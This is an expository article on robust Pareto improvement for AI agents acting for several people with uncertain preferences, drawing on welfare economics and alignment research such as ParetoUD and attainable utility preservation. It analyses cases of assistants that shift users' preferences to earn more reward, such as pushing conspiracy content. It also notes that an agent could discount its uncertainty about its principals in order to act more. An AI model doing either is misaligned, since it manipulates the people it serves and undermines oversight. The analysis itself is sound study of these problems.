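# Robust Pareto improvement under uncertainty about principals' preferences

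## Pareto improvements and uncertain preferences

A robust Pareto improvement is a change that leaves nobody worse off on any plausible account of what the people affected want, and makes somebody better off on at least one such account. The idea extends the ordinary Pareto improvement of welfare economics. It applies whenever an agent acts for several people without knowing exactly what each of them prefers, as a trustee might for several beneficiaries or a software assistant might for a household.

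An ordinary Pareto improvement leaves nobody worse off and at least one person better off. The name comes from Vilfredo Pareto (1848–1923), an Italian engineer and economist. Miller (1998), in *Pareto principle*, illustrates the idea with a group that has shared out a basket of fruit. Suppose people can exchange fruit so that some enjoy their share more and nobody enjoys theirs less. According to the principle, they should keep making such exchanges until none remain. The allocation is then Pareto-efficient, meaning that nobody can gain unless somebody else loses.

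The Pareto principle is appealing largely because it requires so little information. An observer can approve a swap knowing only whether each person gains or loses, without judging whether one person's pleasure in a peach outweighs another's regret for an apple. But the principle seldom settles anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* recounts how John Hicks, Nicholas Kaldor and other economists gave up comparing different people's well-being, which left the Pareto principle as their only ground for judging policies. Since most public policies hurt some group, they could seldom use it to decide whether a policy was an improvement.

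### Why one person may need several models

A principal is a person an agent acts for and whose preferences count in its decision. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, use the word for the individuals, companies or states that might jointly build or obtain an agent. They give each principal one utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the principal prefers. If an action could lead to several outcomes, its expected utility is the average of their numbers, weighted by each outcome's probability.

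In practice an agent rarely knows the function. A preference model is one complete hypothesis about it, and a principal's plausible set contains every model the evidence has not ruled out. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made this uncertainty a design principle for AI. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) restates his proposal that a machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences, that it should start out unsure what they are, and that human behaviour should be its ultimate source of information about them.

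The simplest reason for having several models of a person's preferences is that many utility functions fit the same behaviour. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) note that observation cannot recover the exact function even from someone who acts optimally. Some methods therefore try to identify the whole set of functions that fit. The paper then studies a harder case, a person who is still finding out what she likes, such as a film viewer who tries several genres before deciding that she enjoys thrillers most. It assumes that her average shortfall against the best single choice shrinks to zero over time. An observer can then keep up with her favourite option by copying her last choice. But the paper proves that no algorithm can guarantee a good estimate of how she values everything else, because for any algorithm there is a learner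 on whom its total error grows in proportion to time.

That result matters for cautious agents because comparisons with the status quo often involve options that are nobody's favourite. An agent can be certain what a person likes best and still not know whether she would prefer some middling change to no change.

Economists have a version of the same problem. In *Empirical Welfare Economics*, Chambers and Echenique (2021) replace utility functions with data on past choices and study when an allocation is efficient for *some* utilities consistent with the data. This test is lenient because one favourable set of utilities is enough to pass it. The robust rule instead requires a change to be a Pareto improvement for *every* set of utilities consistent with the data.

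Inconsistent choices are a different matter, and more observation may only make them plainer. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, consider a person who picks x over y when choosing on the day itself, and y over x when choosing a day earlier. They call the time of choice an ancillary condition, meaning a feature of the situation that may sway the choice but that a planner does not treat as relevant to the evaluation. Defaults, the order of presentation and exposure to an arbitrary number can work in the same way. If the person chooses coherently under each condition, an observer can write down one utility function per condition, as though a different self chose each time. (Their own criterion, the unambiguous choice relation, needs no selves: x beats y if the person never chooses y when x is available.)

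A person's choices can also seem inconsistent because her preferences are incomplete, meaning that she doesn't rank some pairs of options but doesn't consider them equally good either. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon show that if she has to choose between two such options, she may pick at random and choose differently next time, so an observer who assumes her preferences are complete will think she is irrational.

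Finally, preferences change. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food, but later asks it to disregard this and order fast food. They give her a separate reward function for each state of mind she could reach, and assume the assistant knows them all. The difficulty is deciding which reward function should count, and it is greater because the assistant's own behaviour affects which one she will have. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) likewise treats a person over time as a series of selves with conflicting interests, and notes that the Pareto criterion across those selves leaves some pairs of consumption plans unranked.

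Each of these reasons produces a set of utility functions, but they justify different ways of reasoning about it. When evidence is missing, one model is right and the others are wrong, so it makes sense to assign each a probability, and good evidence should shrink the set. When Alice changes her mind, both models describe her accurately, but at different times. Giving the later Alice a weight of one half is then a decision about how much she counts, and no observation could show it to be mistaken. A rule that needs no weights can avoid this problem, but it also treats a passing mood the same as a settled conviction.

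### The robust rule

Let *a* be an action and *b* the baseline, the outcome with which the agent compares it. The baseline is often what would happen if the agent did nothing, though there are other candidates. Write Uᵢ for the plausible set of principal *i*. Then *a* is a robust Pareto improvement on *b* if

E[u(a)] ≥ E[u(b)] for every principal *i* and every model *u* in Uᵢ,

and the inequality is strict for at least one principal and one model. An agent that follows the robust rule takes only such actions, or else stays with the baseline. The actions that the rule permits are the admissible ones, and doing nothing is always among them when it is the baseline.

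The expectation E averages over what might happen, but not over what people might want. An admissible action can therefore turn out badly for someone through bad luck, provided that it was a fair prospect for her under every model. Once a model is in the plausible set, its probability makes no difference, so a hypothesis about Ben with a one per cent chance of being true blocks an action as firmly as one with a fifty per cent chance. The admissible actions therefore depend heavily on who or what is included in the set.

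Similar conditions to this inequality appear in several literatures. In *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, Kurata and Nakamura (2026) give each individual a set of utility functions and let her rank one lottery at least as high as another only if its expected utility is at least as high under every function in her set. If two of the functions rank the lotteries in opposite ways, she reserves judgment. Their Pareto axiom requires society to rank a lottery at least as high as another whenever every individual does. When the axiom is applied to *a* and *b*, its premise is exactly the inequality above. Kurata and Nakamura consider people who are unsure of their own tastes, whereas an assistant may be ignorant of tastes that are definite, but the algebra is the same in both cases.

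Carroll and colleagues define a one-person version, "unambiguous desirability". A policy is unambiguously desirable if its expected total reward is at least that of an inaction policy under all of the person's reward functions. Bernheim and Rangel give another one-person version, multi-self Pareto dominance, in which an option must be at least as good as its rival under every ancillary condition and better under at least one.

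### A shared house

To illustrate the differences, suppose an assistant runs a house that Ana and Ben share. It has money for one job this year, and it can't draw lots or combine jobs. It can repair a draught, turn the parking space into a garden, change the heating to suit Ana, or leave things alone.

The assistant has two equally likely models of each principal. Ana 1 feels the cold more than Ana 2 and likes gardens more. Ben 1 has no use for a parking space, while Ben 2 plans to buy a car. The table gives each job's gain in expected utility compared with doing nothing.

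| Action | Ana 1 | Ana 2 | Ben 1 | Ben 2 | Ana, average | Ben, average | Sum of averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave things alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Repair the draught | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Make a garden | 6 | 4 | 5 | −1 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Change the heating | 10 | 10 | −2 | −2 | 10 | −2 | 8 |

Only the repair passes the robust rule. The garden fails only because Ben 2 would lose 1. Averaged over the two models, Ben gains 2 from the garden and Ana gains 5, so it is a Pareto improvement in expectation. It would remain one unless the assistant thought Ben 2 was more than five times as likely as Ben 1. Every robust improvement is also an improvement in expectation, because an action with no negative entry has no negative average, whatever the probabilities. The garden shows that the converse is false.

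The heating fails because Ben loses under both models, so no evidence about which model is true could make it pass, whereas the garden would pass if we learned that Ben will never own a car. Yet the heating has the highest expected sum, 8 against 7 for the garden and 3.5 for the repair.

The heating's total of 8 depends on an arbitrary choice of units, because it adds Ana's utilities to Ben's and a utility scale has no natural unit. Multiplying every number in Ben's columns by 1.5 leaves his preferences unchanged, but the heating then scores 10 − 3 = 7 and the garden 5 + 3 = 8, which reverses their order. A sum is meaningful only after someone has decided how to weigh Ben's units against Ana's. The robust rule avoids this problem because it depends only on the sign of each entry, and multiplying a column by a positive number cannot change a sign.

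The test of improvement in expectation does not compare Ana with Ben, but it does average Ben 1 with Ben 2, which requires their units to match. If Ben 2's column alone is multiplied by six, the garden's −1 becomes −6 and Ben's average falls to −0.5, so the garden is no longer an improvement even in expectation.

The robust rule doesn't depend on units because it uses only the signs of gains and losses, but this means it ignores their size. It would forbid the garden even if the garden were worth 600 units to Ana and left Ben 2 worse off by a hundredth of a unit. Anyone who thinks this trade is obviously right already accepts some comparison between people, however rough.

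### Improving on a baseline and being efficient

An action improves on a baseline if nobody does worse than they would have done under that baseline. An action is efficient if no other available action is at least as good for everyone and better for someone, so efficiency does not depend on a baseline. An action can have either property without the other, though the two are easy to confuse.

Critch and Russell call a policy Pareto-optimal if any policy that does better for one principal does worse for another. In their main example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value a whole cake at 30 and half a cake at 20. Giving Alice the whole cake whatever happens is Pareto-optimal, since every other policy gives her less. But if the two would otherwise have shared the cake equally, this policy leaves Bob with no cake instead of half.

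In the house example, changing the heating is efficient because no other job gives Ana as much, but it is not an improvement on leaving things alone. A half-finished repair, with half the gain in every column, would pass the robust rule but be inefficient, because the full repair is better under all four models. Carroll and colleagues therefore first discard every policy that does worse than inaction under some reward function, then choose a remaining policy that no other remaining policy dominates. This procedure selects the full repair from the table.

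Judged by average gains alone, however, the garden dominates the repair, since Ana gets 5 instead of 1.5 and Ben gets 2 either way. An assistant that trusted its probabilities and its units would therefore choose the garden. An assistant following the robust rule chooses the repair anyway, to protect Ben in case his preferences are those of Ben 2.

### Three positions

Some researchers address this problem by requiring agreement across all the models. Carroll and colleagues propose a version of this requirement for AI systems that may influence the people they serve, but warn that inaction may be the only policy that meets it. Bernheim and Rangel defend a similarly cautious approach for a single person whose choices conflict.

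Other researchers would limit how much the agent changes and worry less about working out who wants what. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes two leading proposals. Relative reachability, from Krakovna and colleagues, penalises actions that reduce the agent's ability to reach desirable states. Attainable utility preservation, from Turner and colleagues, penalises actions that substantially alter how well the agent could pursue a range of auxiliary goals. Both are impact penalties, which lower an agent's score for changing the world, or its own prospects, relative to a baseline. In the garden example, these researchers would probably worry that a dug-up parking space is hard to restore, whether or not Ben ever buys a car.

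The remaining position is to weigh gains against losses. The classic argument for it is a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, a planner who maximises expected social welfare and respects individual preferences over risky prospects must maximise a weighted sum of individual utilities. Critch and Russell apply this approach to agents with several principals, and show that the weights have to shift over time when the principals hold different beliefs. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note that most current language-model assistants treat one user as the sole source of authority. They formalise serving several users as maximising a weighted sum of the users' utilities, within limits set by authority and privacy, and leave the weights to be set by someone outside the system. With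 equal weights and the units in the table, an assistant built on that formula would change the heating.

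## The case for acting only when every preference model agrees

An agent that can influence people can please them either by doing what they want or by changing their preferences to match what it does. If its designers measure only satisfaction, the agent has no reason to prefer the first, honest way. Carroll and colleagues base their case for caution on this problem.

A person's cognitive state includes everything that affects her evaluations at a given moment, such as her beliefs, emotions and preferences. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, which scores every step the assistant takes. If no policy is best under all of these reward functions, the situation is called "normatively ambiguous".

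In the main example, an assistant chooses at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist if it shows them and returns to his natural state if it stops. Natural Bob values a step with conspiracy content at −100 and a step without it at 10. Conspiracist Bob values the same steps at 100 and −100. Each self also has a view about what should happen while the other is present. Natural Bob wouldn't want the content even if he came to enjoy it, and conspiracist Bob would want it even if he stopped enjoying it.

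Suppose the assistant adds up the scores that Bob gives at each moment, which is roughly what a recommender system does when it maximises clicks over a long period. Showing conspiracy content from the start scores -100 on the first step, while Bob is still his natural self, and 100 on each later step. Over three steps the total is 100, compared with 30 for leaving him alone. So over any period longer than two steps, this assistant gets the highest total by turning Bob into someone he didn't want to become.

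### Comparing a policy with inaction

Unambiguous desirability, Carroll and colleagues' one-person version of the robust rule, excludes such a policy. In symbols, a policy π passes if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every cognitive state θ that the assistant could bring about.

Here π_noop is the policy of always doing nothing, and EU_θ(π) is the expected total reward when the reward function for θ scores every step, including steps at which the person is in a state other than θ. Natural Bob loses 110 for each step of conspiracy content, so a policy fails if it has even a small chance of showing that content. Conspiracist Bob would be far happier with the content, but the policy still fails because it must pass under every reward function.

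The assistant also gains nothing by changing Bob into someone who would judge it more favourably. Conspiracist Bob is on the list of selves from the start, whether or not he ever exists, and natural Bob stays on the list after he no longer exists. This is an important advantage over methods that consult only the selves who currently exist.

Inaction always passes the test, so Carroll and colleagues also require that no other passing policy dominates the chosen one. This combined objective, which they call ParetoUD, sometimes leads to action. In another of their examples, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor currently likes both careers equally, but would prefer cooking after becoming a cook and teaching after becoming a teacher. All three versions of Taylor think staying undecided is worst. Under ParetoUD, the assistant should therefore encourage one of the careers,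 but it could choose either because neither dominates the other.

They compare ParetoUD with seven other objectives. The table applies all eight to Bob, starting from his natural state.

| Objective | Whose scores count | What happens to Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The self present at each step | Sees conspiracies if the period exceeds two steps | Favours turning people into selves who give high scores |
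| Final reward | The self present at the end | Sees conspiracies | Ignores all earlier selves |
| Initial reward | The self present at the start | Stays as he is | Can lock in early preferences, or make later selves miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | The selves who would have existed without the assistant | Stays as he is | Gives up on helping people's preferences improve |
| Constrained real-time reward | The self present at each step, but the assistant may not alter how preferences develop | Stays as he is | May allow little except inaction |
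| Myopic reward | The present self, looking one step ahead | Stays as he is | Limits what the assistant can do, and can still favour clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One self whom the designers choose | Depends on their choice | Somebody has to decide which self is right |
| ParetoUD | Every self the assistant could bring about | Stays as he is | May allow only inaction |

Several of these objectives protect Bob, but all except ParetoUD can lead to policies that are worse than inaction for some self. For example, an assistant that maximises initial reward can change your preferences and leave you worse off by the new ones, even though it seems to have no reason to change them. Carroll and colleagues show this with a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. The assistant pushes him into poetry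 and keeps him there, at a reward of −10 per step by his new preferences. Under ParetoUD, the assistant leaves him alone. It isn't obvious that this is right, since his ambition goes unfulfilled, but the assistant hasn't made things worse by either his original preferences or his new ones.

More fundamentally, real-time reward can override a preference that all of a person's selves share. Carroll and colleagues construct a case in which a person's ordinary self scores inaction 5 and influence 0, while her altered self scores inaction 25 and influence 20. Both would rather the assistant did nothing. But influence puts her in the altered state, where every score is higher. Over three steps, influencing her twice and then stopping earns 0, 20 and 25, for a total of 45, whereas doing nothing earns 15. Her ordinary self would give that plan 5 and inaction 15, and her altered self would give the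 plan 65 and inaction 75. The plan comes out ahead only because the objective adds one self's scores to the other's, as though they shared a unit. Comparing each self's scores only with that same self's scores prevents this mistake.

### The price of agreement

Carroll and colleagues don't claim to have solved the problem, and warn that in many settings inaction may be the only option that qualifies. Other options can qualify only if the disagreement between the selves is limited.

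A second example, with the same numbers as Bob's, shows the drawback of this approach. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she assigns the nudge a reward of −100, but once energised she assigns it 100 and wishes the trainer had nudged her sooner. Many people would want the trainer to help Diana and the recommender to leave Bob alone. Yet the two problems are mathematically identical, so no formula that uses only the rewards and transitions can treat them differently. ParetoUD does not nudge Diana. It avoids having to judge which influence is legitimate, but it also withholds influence that would have helped some people.

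When only inaction passes, Carroll and colleagues suggest that developers should reconsider whether to build the system at all. This seems right. If every useful policy would leave some self worse off, deploying the system means overriding that self, and developers should at least know that they are doing so. But ParetoUD gives developers who think energised Diana has the better claim no way to act on that judgement.

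### From one person's selves to several principals

So far the argument concerns one person whose possible reward functions the assistant knows. Carroll and colleagues think this assumption makes their conclusion stronger, because the difficulty remains even with full knowledge. An agent with several principals and uncertain information can use the same test if it replaces the list of selves with a list of pairs, each with a principal and one model from that principal's plausible set. In the shared house there are four pairs: Ana 1, Ana 2, Ben 1 and Ben 2.

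The arithmetic is the same, but the reasons for it differ. Both versions of Bob could really exist, whereas an action that is bad only according to a false model of Ben harms nobody. Requiring Ben's models to agree guards against misreading him, while fairness is the reason to require that neither Ana nor Ben does worse.

Someone could accept the fairness requirement without the precaution. They would average each principal's gains over the models and plant the garden, since Ana and Ben both gain on average. The robust rule's precaution therefore needs a separate defence, and the best one is the guarantee it provides.

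### What the rule guarantees

Let u*ᵢ be the true utility function of principal *i*, and suppose that the plausible set Uᵢ contains it. An admissible action *a* satisfies E[u(a)] ≥ E[u(b)] for every *u* in Uᵢ, including u*ᵢ. If every principal's set contains their true utility function, then *a* leaves no principal worse off in expectation than *b* does, by that principal's own standard.

The guarantee depends on the agent having the right probabilities for the outcomes, because the expectation is calculated from them. If the agent badly misjudges how often draught repairs go wrong, the guarantee can fail even if the agent knows everyone's tastes perfectly.

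This also means that nobody has to settle how much each person counts. Every true gain is at least zero, so any sum of the gains with non-negative weights is at least zero. Even if Ana and Ben disagree about whose comfort matters more, the repair is at least as good as doing nothing under any such weights.

The guarantee also holds however many actions the agent considers. An agent that picks the action with the highest estimated benefit tends to pick one whose benefit it has overestimated, and searching through more options makes this worse. Under the robust rule, every action that passes is safe if the plausible sets contain the principals' true preferences. Repeated decisions don't weaken the guarantee either, as long as the sets and the preferences stay the same.

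But a plausible set can miss the truth. Let dᵢ be the probability that Uᵢ does not contain u*ᵢ. The probability that at least one set misses is no greater than the sum of these probabilities, a fact known as the union bound. The guarantee therefore holds with probability at least

1 − (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ).

With two people and a 1% chance of a miss for each, the chance that both sets contain the truth is at least 98%. With 100 people at 1% each, this lower bound is a useless 0%. The true figure depends on how the errors are related. If they are independent, the chance that all 100 sets contain the truth is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If they all come from one shared mistake, so that the sets are either all right or all wrong, it is 99%. An agent that doesn't know how its errors are related and wants 95% assurance for 100 people has to reduce each dᵢ to 0.05%.

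Without better evidence, the only way to do this is to put more models in each set. Carroll and colleagues point out that adding a reward function makes unambiguous desirability harder to satisfy and efficiency easier to satisfy. Larger sets will therefore block more actions and make it harder for the agent to choose among those that remain. A larger group hinders the agent in two ways, since each new member can object and everyone's set has to grow.

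This calculation somewhat overstates the actual harm. When a set omits a person's true preferences, the agent has failed to check the action against them, but the action may still suit that person. Each person also keeps a 99% assurance however large the group is. In a group of 100, we should expect about one person to lack protection, which seems tolerable if the agent is arranging a street party but much less so if it is rationing medicine.

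The bound also requires the agent to estimate probabilities, which the rule seemed to avoid. The agent needs some idea of how probable the models are to decide which ones to leave out of a plausible set. Leaving out a one-in-a-thousand hypothesis about Ben slightly weakens his protection, but keeping it may block the garden. The rule therefore still needs some probabilities, though fewer than averaging does.

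### Inertia in decision theory

The economist Truman Bewley proposed a similar rule in the 1980s for people who are unsure about facts. Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Social Decisions*, define the preferences he introduced as follows. A person has one utility function *u* and a set *P* of probability distributions that she finds plausible. She prefers an option *f* to an option *g* only if

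E_p[u(f)] ≥ E_p[u(g)] for every *p* in *P*.

If the distributions disagree, she doesn't rank the two options. The robust rule has the same form, but it uses one probability distribution and many utility functions instead of the reverse.

Suppose someone who cares only about expected money can take a bet that pays £100 if it rains tomorrow and costs £60 if it doesn't. She thinks the chance of rain is between 30% and 50%. The bet's expected value is −£12 at 30% and £20 at 50%, so she doesn't rank it against declining.

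That leaves open what she should do. Under Bewley's inertia assumption, she keeps the status quo unless an alternative is better under every distribution, so she declines the bet. If she already held it, she would keep it, because giving it up isn't better under every distribution either.

There is a good argument for inertia, even though it may seem odd that her choice depends on where she starts. If she felt free to choose arbitrarily between options she doesn't rank, she might accept the bet and then pay £1 to get out of it, since she also doesn't rank a certain loss of £1 against a bet worth between −£12 and £20. She would end up £1 poorer, whatever the chance of rain. Inertia prevents both steps, which is an advantage for an agent that makes many decisions on other people's behalf.

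An alternative is to turn the incomplete ranking into a complete one. Danan and colleagues show that almost any consistent way of doing so scores each option by a mixture of its lowest and highest expected utility, where the weight on the lowest measures caution and can vary from option to option. The most cautious version uses only the lowest. Under this version, the person would also decline the rain bet, since −£12 is less than zero. But if she already held the bet, she would give it up, whereas under inertia she would keep it. Caution about bad outcomes is therefore a different principle from favouring the status quo, and the robust rule relies on the latter.

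An agent can respect incomplete preferences only if it can find out about them. Benavoli and colleagues note that developers who train language models on human preferences usually make annotators choose between two answers, with no way to report that they can't rank them. The resulting data therefore don't identify the cases in which an agent following the robust rule should not act.

### Aggregating sets of utilities

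Harsanyi's theorem shows that respecting unanimous preferences leads to a weighted sum of utilities, but it assumes that each person has a single utility function. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, 2015) extends it to people with sets of utility functions. The result covers both people who can't rank some options and people whose preferences are complete but only partly known to an observer, so it applies to an agent that is uncertain about its principals' preferences.

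Society has a set of its own and ranks lotteries by unanimity within it, as the individuals do. If society must also go along with every ranking that all the individuals share, then, given a technical condition on the sets, every social utility function u₀ must have the form

u₀ = θ₁u₁ + θ₂u₂ + … + θₙuₙ + γ,

where each uᵢ comes from individual *i*'s set, each weight θᵢ is zero or more, and γ is a constant that doesn't affect the ranking.

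This result gives the robust rule only limited support, because a society can respect unanimous preferences without refusing, as the rule does, to rank anything without unanimity. A society that keeps every combination of this form ranks two lotteries only when all the individuals agree under all their functions, as the robust rule does. But a society that keeps a single combination ranks every pair of lotteries and still never goes against a unanimous preference.

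The house example shows what that refusal involves. The repair beats doing nothing under every combination of models and weights, as long as at least one person has positive weight. Under models Ana 2 and Ben 2, the garden scores 4θ_A − θ_B, which is negative only if Ben's weight is more than four times Ana's. So the robust rule rejects the garden because of weightings that few people would defend, at least if the table's units are roughly comparable. If Ana and Ben agreed that neither should count more than three times as much as the other, the garden would pass. But the heating would pass too, since 10θ_A − 2θ_B is positive under the same limit, even though Ben loses from the heating under both of his models. Someone who wants to be sure of protecting Ben therefore has a reason not to limit the weights at all.

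Danan and colleagues also find that society can't always settle people's weights before settling their utility functions. In one example, there are two social utility functions. One gives the first person a weight of three quarters, and the other gives her one quarter. Her weight depends on which of the second person's utility functions society uses.

An incomplete ranking can still be useful. Miyagishima and Yoshida (2026), in *Separable social welfare evaluation without completeness*, argue that completeness is often too demanding in practice and that partial rankings can guide policy on problems such as pandemic response, where people disagree about how much inequality matters.

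### Agreement for opposite reasons

People sometimes agree only because one of them is mistaken, which is a problem for all of these arguments because they treat agreement as a good reason to act. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, describe Ann and Bill, who have a dollar each and care only about expected money. Ann thinks there is a two-thirds chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, and Bill thinks the chance is one third. They bet their dollars on it. Each expects to end up with $1.33 on average, so the bet is a Pareto improvement judged by their own beliefs. But they have only two dollars between them, so they can't both be right about the odds.

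Philippe Mongin called this spurious unanimity. Ann and Bill each want the other's dollar, but they also hold opposite beliefs, so the two disagreements cancel out and both favor the trade. Gilboa and colleagues compare this with a trade in which Alice, who prefers apples, and Bob, who prefers bananas, swap fruit. The two trades are identical in the standard economic model, but Ann and Bill's depends on their beliefs, which can be wrong in a way that tastes can't.

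Everyone affected must prefer a change given their own beliefs. Their remedy adds that there must also be some single belief under which they would all prefer it. The oil bet fails, because no probability makes both sides of it profitable. Trades that share risk can pass. In one of their examples, Agnes has an idea for a company that would make $10 million if it succeeded, and Barry would put up the $1 million it needs in return for half the profit. Agnes puts the chance of success at 90% and Barry at 30%. The deal doesn't depend on this disagreement, since Barry expects to gain at any probability above one sixth.

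Under the robust rule, the agent will reject the bet if it uses its own probabilities to calculate everyone's expected gains. Let *p* be the agent's probability that oil will be expensive. Ann's expected gain is 2p − 1 dollars and Bill's is 1 − 2p, so one of them has an expected loss unless *p* is one half, in which case both expected gains are zero.

Spurious unanimity can still enter through the preference models. Carroll and colleagues observe that current methods of learning reward functions from behaviour don't separate what people want from what they believe. An assistant that saw both Ann and Bill eager to bet could conclude that the bet was good for each of them under every model that fitted their behaviour, and approve it. So the rule prevents this only if its preference models describe tastes alone. Even then, the agent may protect Ann poorly, because it combines her tastes with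 its own view of the facts, and she may know more about oil than it does.

Danan and colleagues (2016) offer a way to respect people's beliefs as well. They give each individual one utility function and a range of plausible probability models, and require society to prefer a policy whenever every individual prefers it under every model in her range. They also assume that tastes are diverse enough that, for each individual, there are two outcomes that everyone except her is indifferent between. Their first theorem shows that society must then use a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, and may use only probability models that everyone with a positive weight finds plausible.

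They illustrate this with European climate policy. Suppose the French government thinks that, under some policy, the chance of warming reaching 4°C is between 10% and 50%, and the British government thinks it is between 40% and 60%. The European Commission must then use only probabilities between 40% and 50%, the range both governments accept, so its beliefs are more precise than either government's.

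This answers the objection whenever people's ranges overlap. If everyone prefers a policy at every probability in their range, they all prefer it at any probability they share, so a single belief can justify the agreement, as Gilboa and colleagues' condition requires. Suppose Ann and Bill were less sure, and Ann put the probability of expensive oil between 40% and 70% while Bill put it between 30% and 60%. At 40%, Ann expects only 80 cents from the bet, so she no longer prefers it across her whole range, and the spurious agreement disappears.

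When the ranges don't overlap, society can respect unanimous preferences only by giving somebody no weight. If everyone has a single precise belief and no two people share the same one, one person becomes a dictator. Danan and colleagues therefore propose a weaker principle, which applies only to policies whose possible outcomes, including mixtures of those outcomes, everyone ranks in the same way. Under this common-taste restriction, society may use any weighted average of the models that individuals find plausible. If the French range were 10% to 30%, the Commission could use anything from 10% to 60%. The restriction rightly excludes the oil bet, because Ann and Bill rank its outcomes in opposite ways. It will also exclude much of what a household assistant does, since people who live together rarely want exactly the same things.

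### Treating shared doubt as agreement

The robust rule lets an agent act only when everyone clearly gains. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) gives a strong reason not to relax this rule by letting the agent act whenever nobody is sure that they would be better off without the change. The paper studies what it calls the dual of the Pareto principle, which says that if no individual judges X to be at least as good as Y, then society shouldn't either. Its impossibility result applies to this dual principle but not to the ordinary Pareto principle behind the robust rule.

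In their example, two politicians compare the status quo, worth 0 to both, with a reform. Ann gets 30 from the reform in one state of the world and −70 in the other, and Bob gets the reverse. Both think the chance of Ann's good state is between 20% and 80%. At 80% Ann expects 10 from the reform, so she can't conclude that the status quo is at least as good. At 20% Bob expects 10, so he can't conclude this either. Under the dual principle, society then can't conclude it, even though the reform averages −20 across the two politicians at every probability in the range. Their hesitation is spurious even though they share the same beliefs, because each is thinking of a probability at which the other would do badly.

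Kurata and Nakamura prove that this conflict is general. When tastes are diverse, a society that follows the dual principle can give positive weight to several people only if they all hold the same precise belief. Otherwise one person's tastes decide everything. An agent should therefore be wary of treating shared doubt as permission to act.

Kurata and Nakamura get a more useful result by limiting the dual principle to cases in which tastes agree. Suppose that Ann and Bob would each get 30 from a reform in the good state and −70 in the bad one, so the reform is worthwhile only if the good state has a probability of at least 70%. Ann puts that probability between 60% and 80%, and Bob puts it between 20% and 30%, so neither can say that the reform is at least as good as the status quo. Under Danan and colleagues' common-taste restriction, society could still adopt 80% as its only belief and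 go ahead. Kurata and Nakamura's version forbids this because it requires every combination of the individuals' plausible beliefs to contribute to some belief that society holds, so society can't keep only the 80% estimate.

A more radical worry is that everyone's beliefs are wrong. In *Robust Social Planning*, Mudekereza (2025) considers a planner who adds up individuals' utilities but fears that all of their probability models are distorted. Under the paper's assumptions, she adopts one individual's belief and ignores the others. If she can choose freely among the available beliefs, she does best by her own measure of welfare with a single one, and she still doesn't blend them if she has to keep the whole range. In a February 2026 revision, *Robust Aggregation of Preferences*, Mudekereza keeps this result and says that avoiding it would require people to have different tastes and some beliefs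 in common.

That planner has to rank every policy, while an agent following the robust rule does not, so the result doesn't apply directly to the rule. But it suggests a danger in letting an agent choose its own plausible sets. Narrower sets let more actions pass, so an agent whose developers reward it for getting things done would have a reason to narrow them by discounting its uncertainty about what its principals want.

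## The case for limiting the agent's effects

The robust rule protects people only against losses that some model in their plausible sets predicts. Suppose the assistant in the shared house has only one model of Ben, in which he has no use for the parking space. The rule then allows the garden. But if Ben's mother drives over every Sunday and parks there, he loses something the assistant never considered. Checking that model more carefully wouldn't have helped.

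Some AI safety researchers conclude that an agent that can't verify a benefit should keep its effects small. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) reaches this view by treating agent design as a repeated process in which designers give the agent a reward function, watch what it does, and correct the function when they notice a mistake. A factory robot that goes to the wrong place does little harm, because the corrected robot will do better, but no later correction will repair expensive equipment that the robot breaks. The agent should therefore preserve its ability to pursue the correct objective, even before anyone has specified it.

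An agent that stays able to achieve a handful of arbitrary goals will usually stay able to achieve the right one too, but only if different goals tend to need the same things. Turner and colleagues think they do. For example, spilled paint interferes with every goal that requires a clean floor, and a broken machine interferes with every goal that requires one of its products.

### Attainable utility preservation

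Their method, attainable utility preservation, turns this idea into a penalty. The designers choose a main reward function R for the task and a set of auxiliary reward functions R₁, …, Rₙ. The auxiliary functions can be random, and the correct reward function doesn't have to be among them.

Before acting, the agent makes two estimates for each auxiliary function. One is the total reward it could collect if it took action *a* now and then did its best to maximise that function. The other is the total it could collect if it did nothing now and then did its best. Write these as Qᵢ(a) and Qᵢ(∅). (Rewards further in the future count for slightly less.) The agent adds up the absolute differences, divides by a scale so that the units of the auxiliary rewards don't matter, and subtracts the result from its main reward:

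score(a) = R(a) − λ × (|Q₁(a) − Q₁(∅)| + … + |Qₙ(a) − Qₙ(∅)|) / (Q₁(∅) + … + Qₙ(∅)).

The weight λ sets how cautious the agent is. Doing nothing never incurs a penalty.

Suppose the household assistant is considering digging up the parking space, and has three auxiliary goals: keeping a car there, growing vegetables, and keeping the house warm. If it does nothing, it could score 10, 1 and 5 on these goals. If it digs, it could score 2, 7 and 5. The differences are 8, 6 and 0, which add up to 14, and the scale is 16. With λ = 0.67, the default in the 2019 experiments, the penalty is 0.67 × 14/16, or about 0.59. The assistant will dig only if its main reward for the garden is higher than that.

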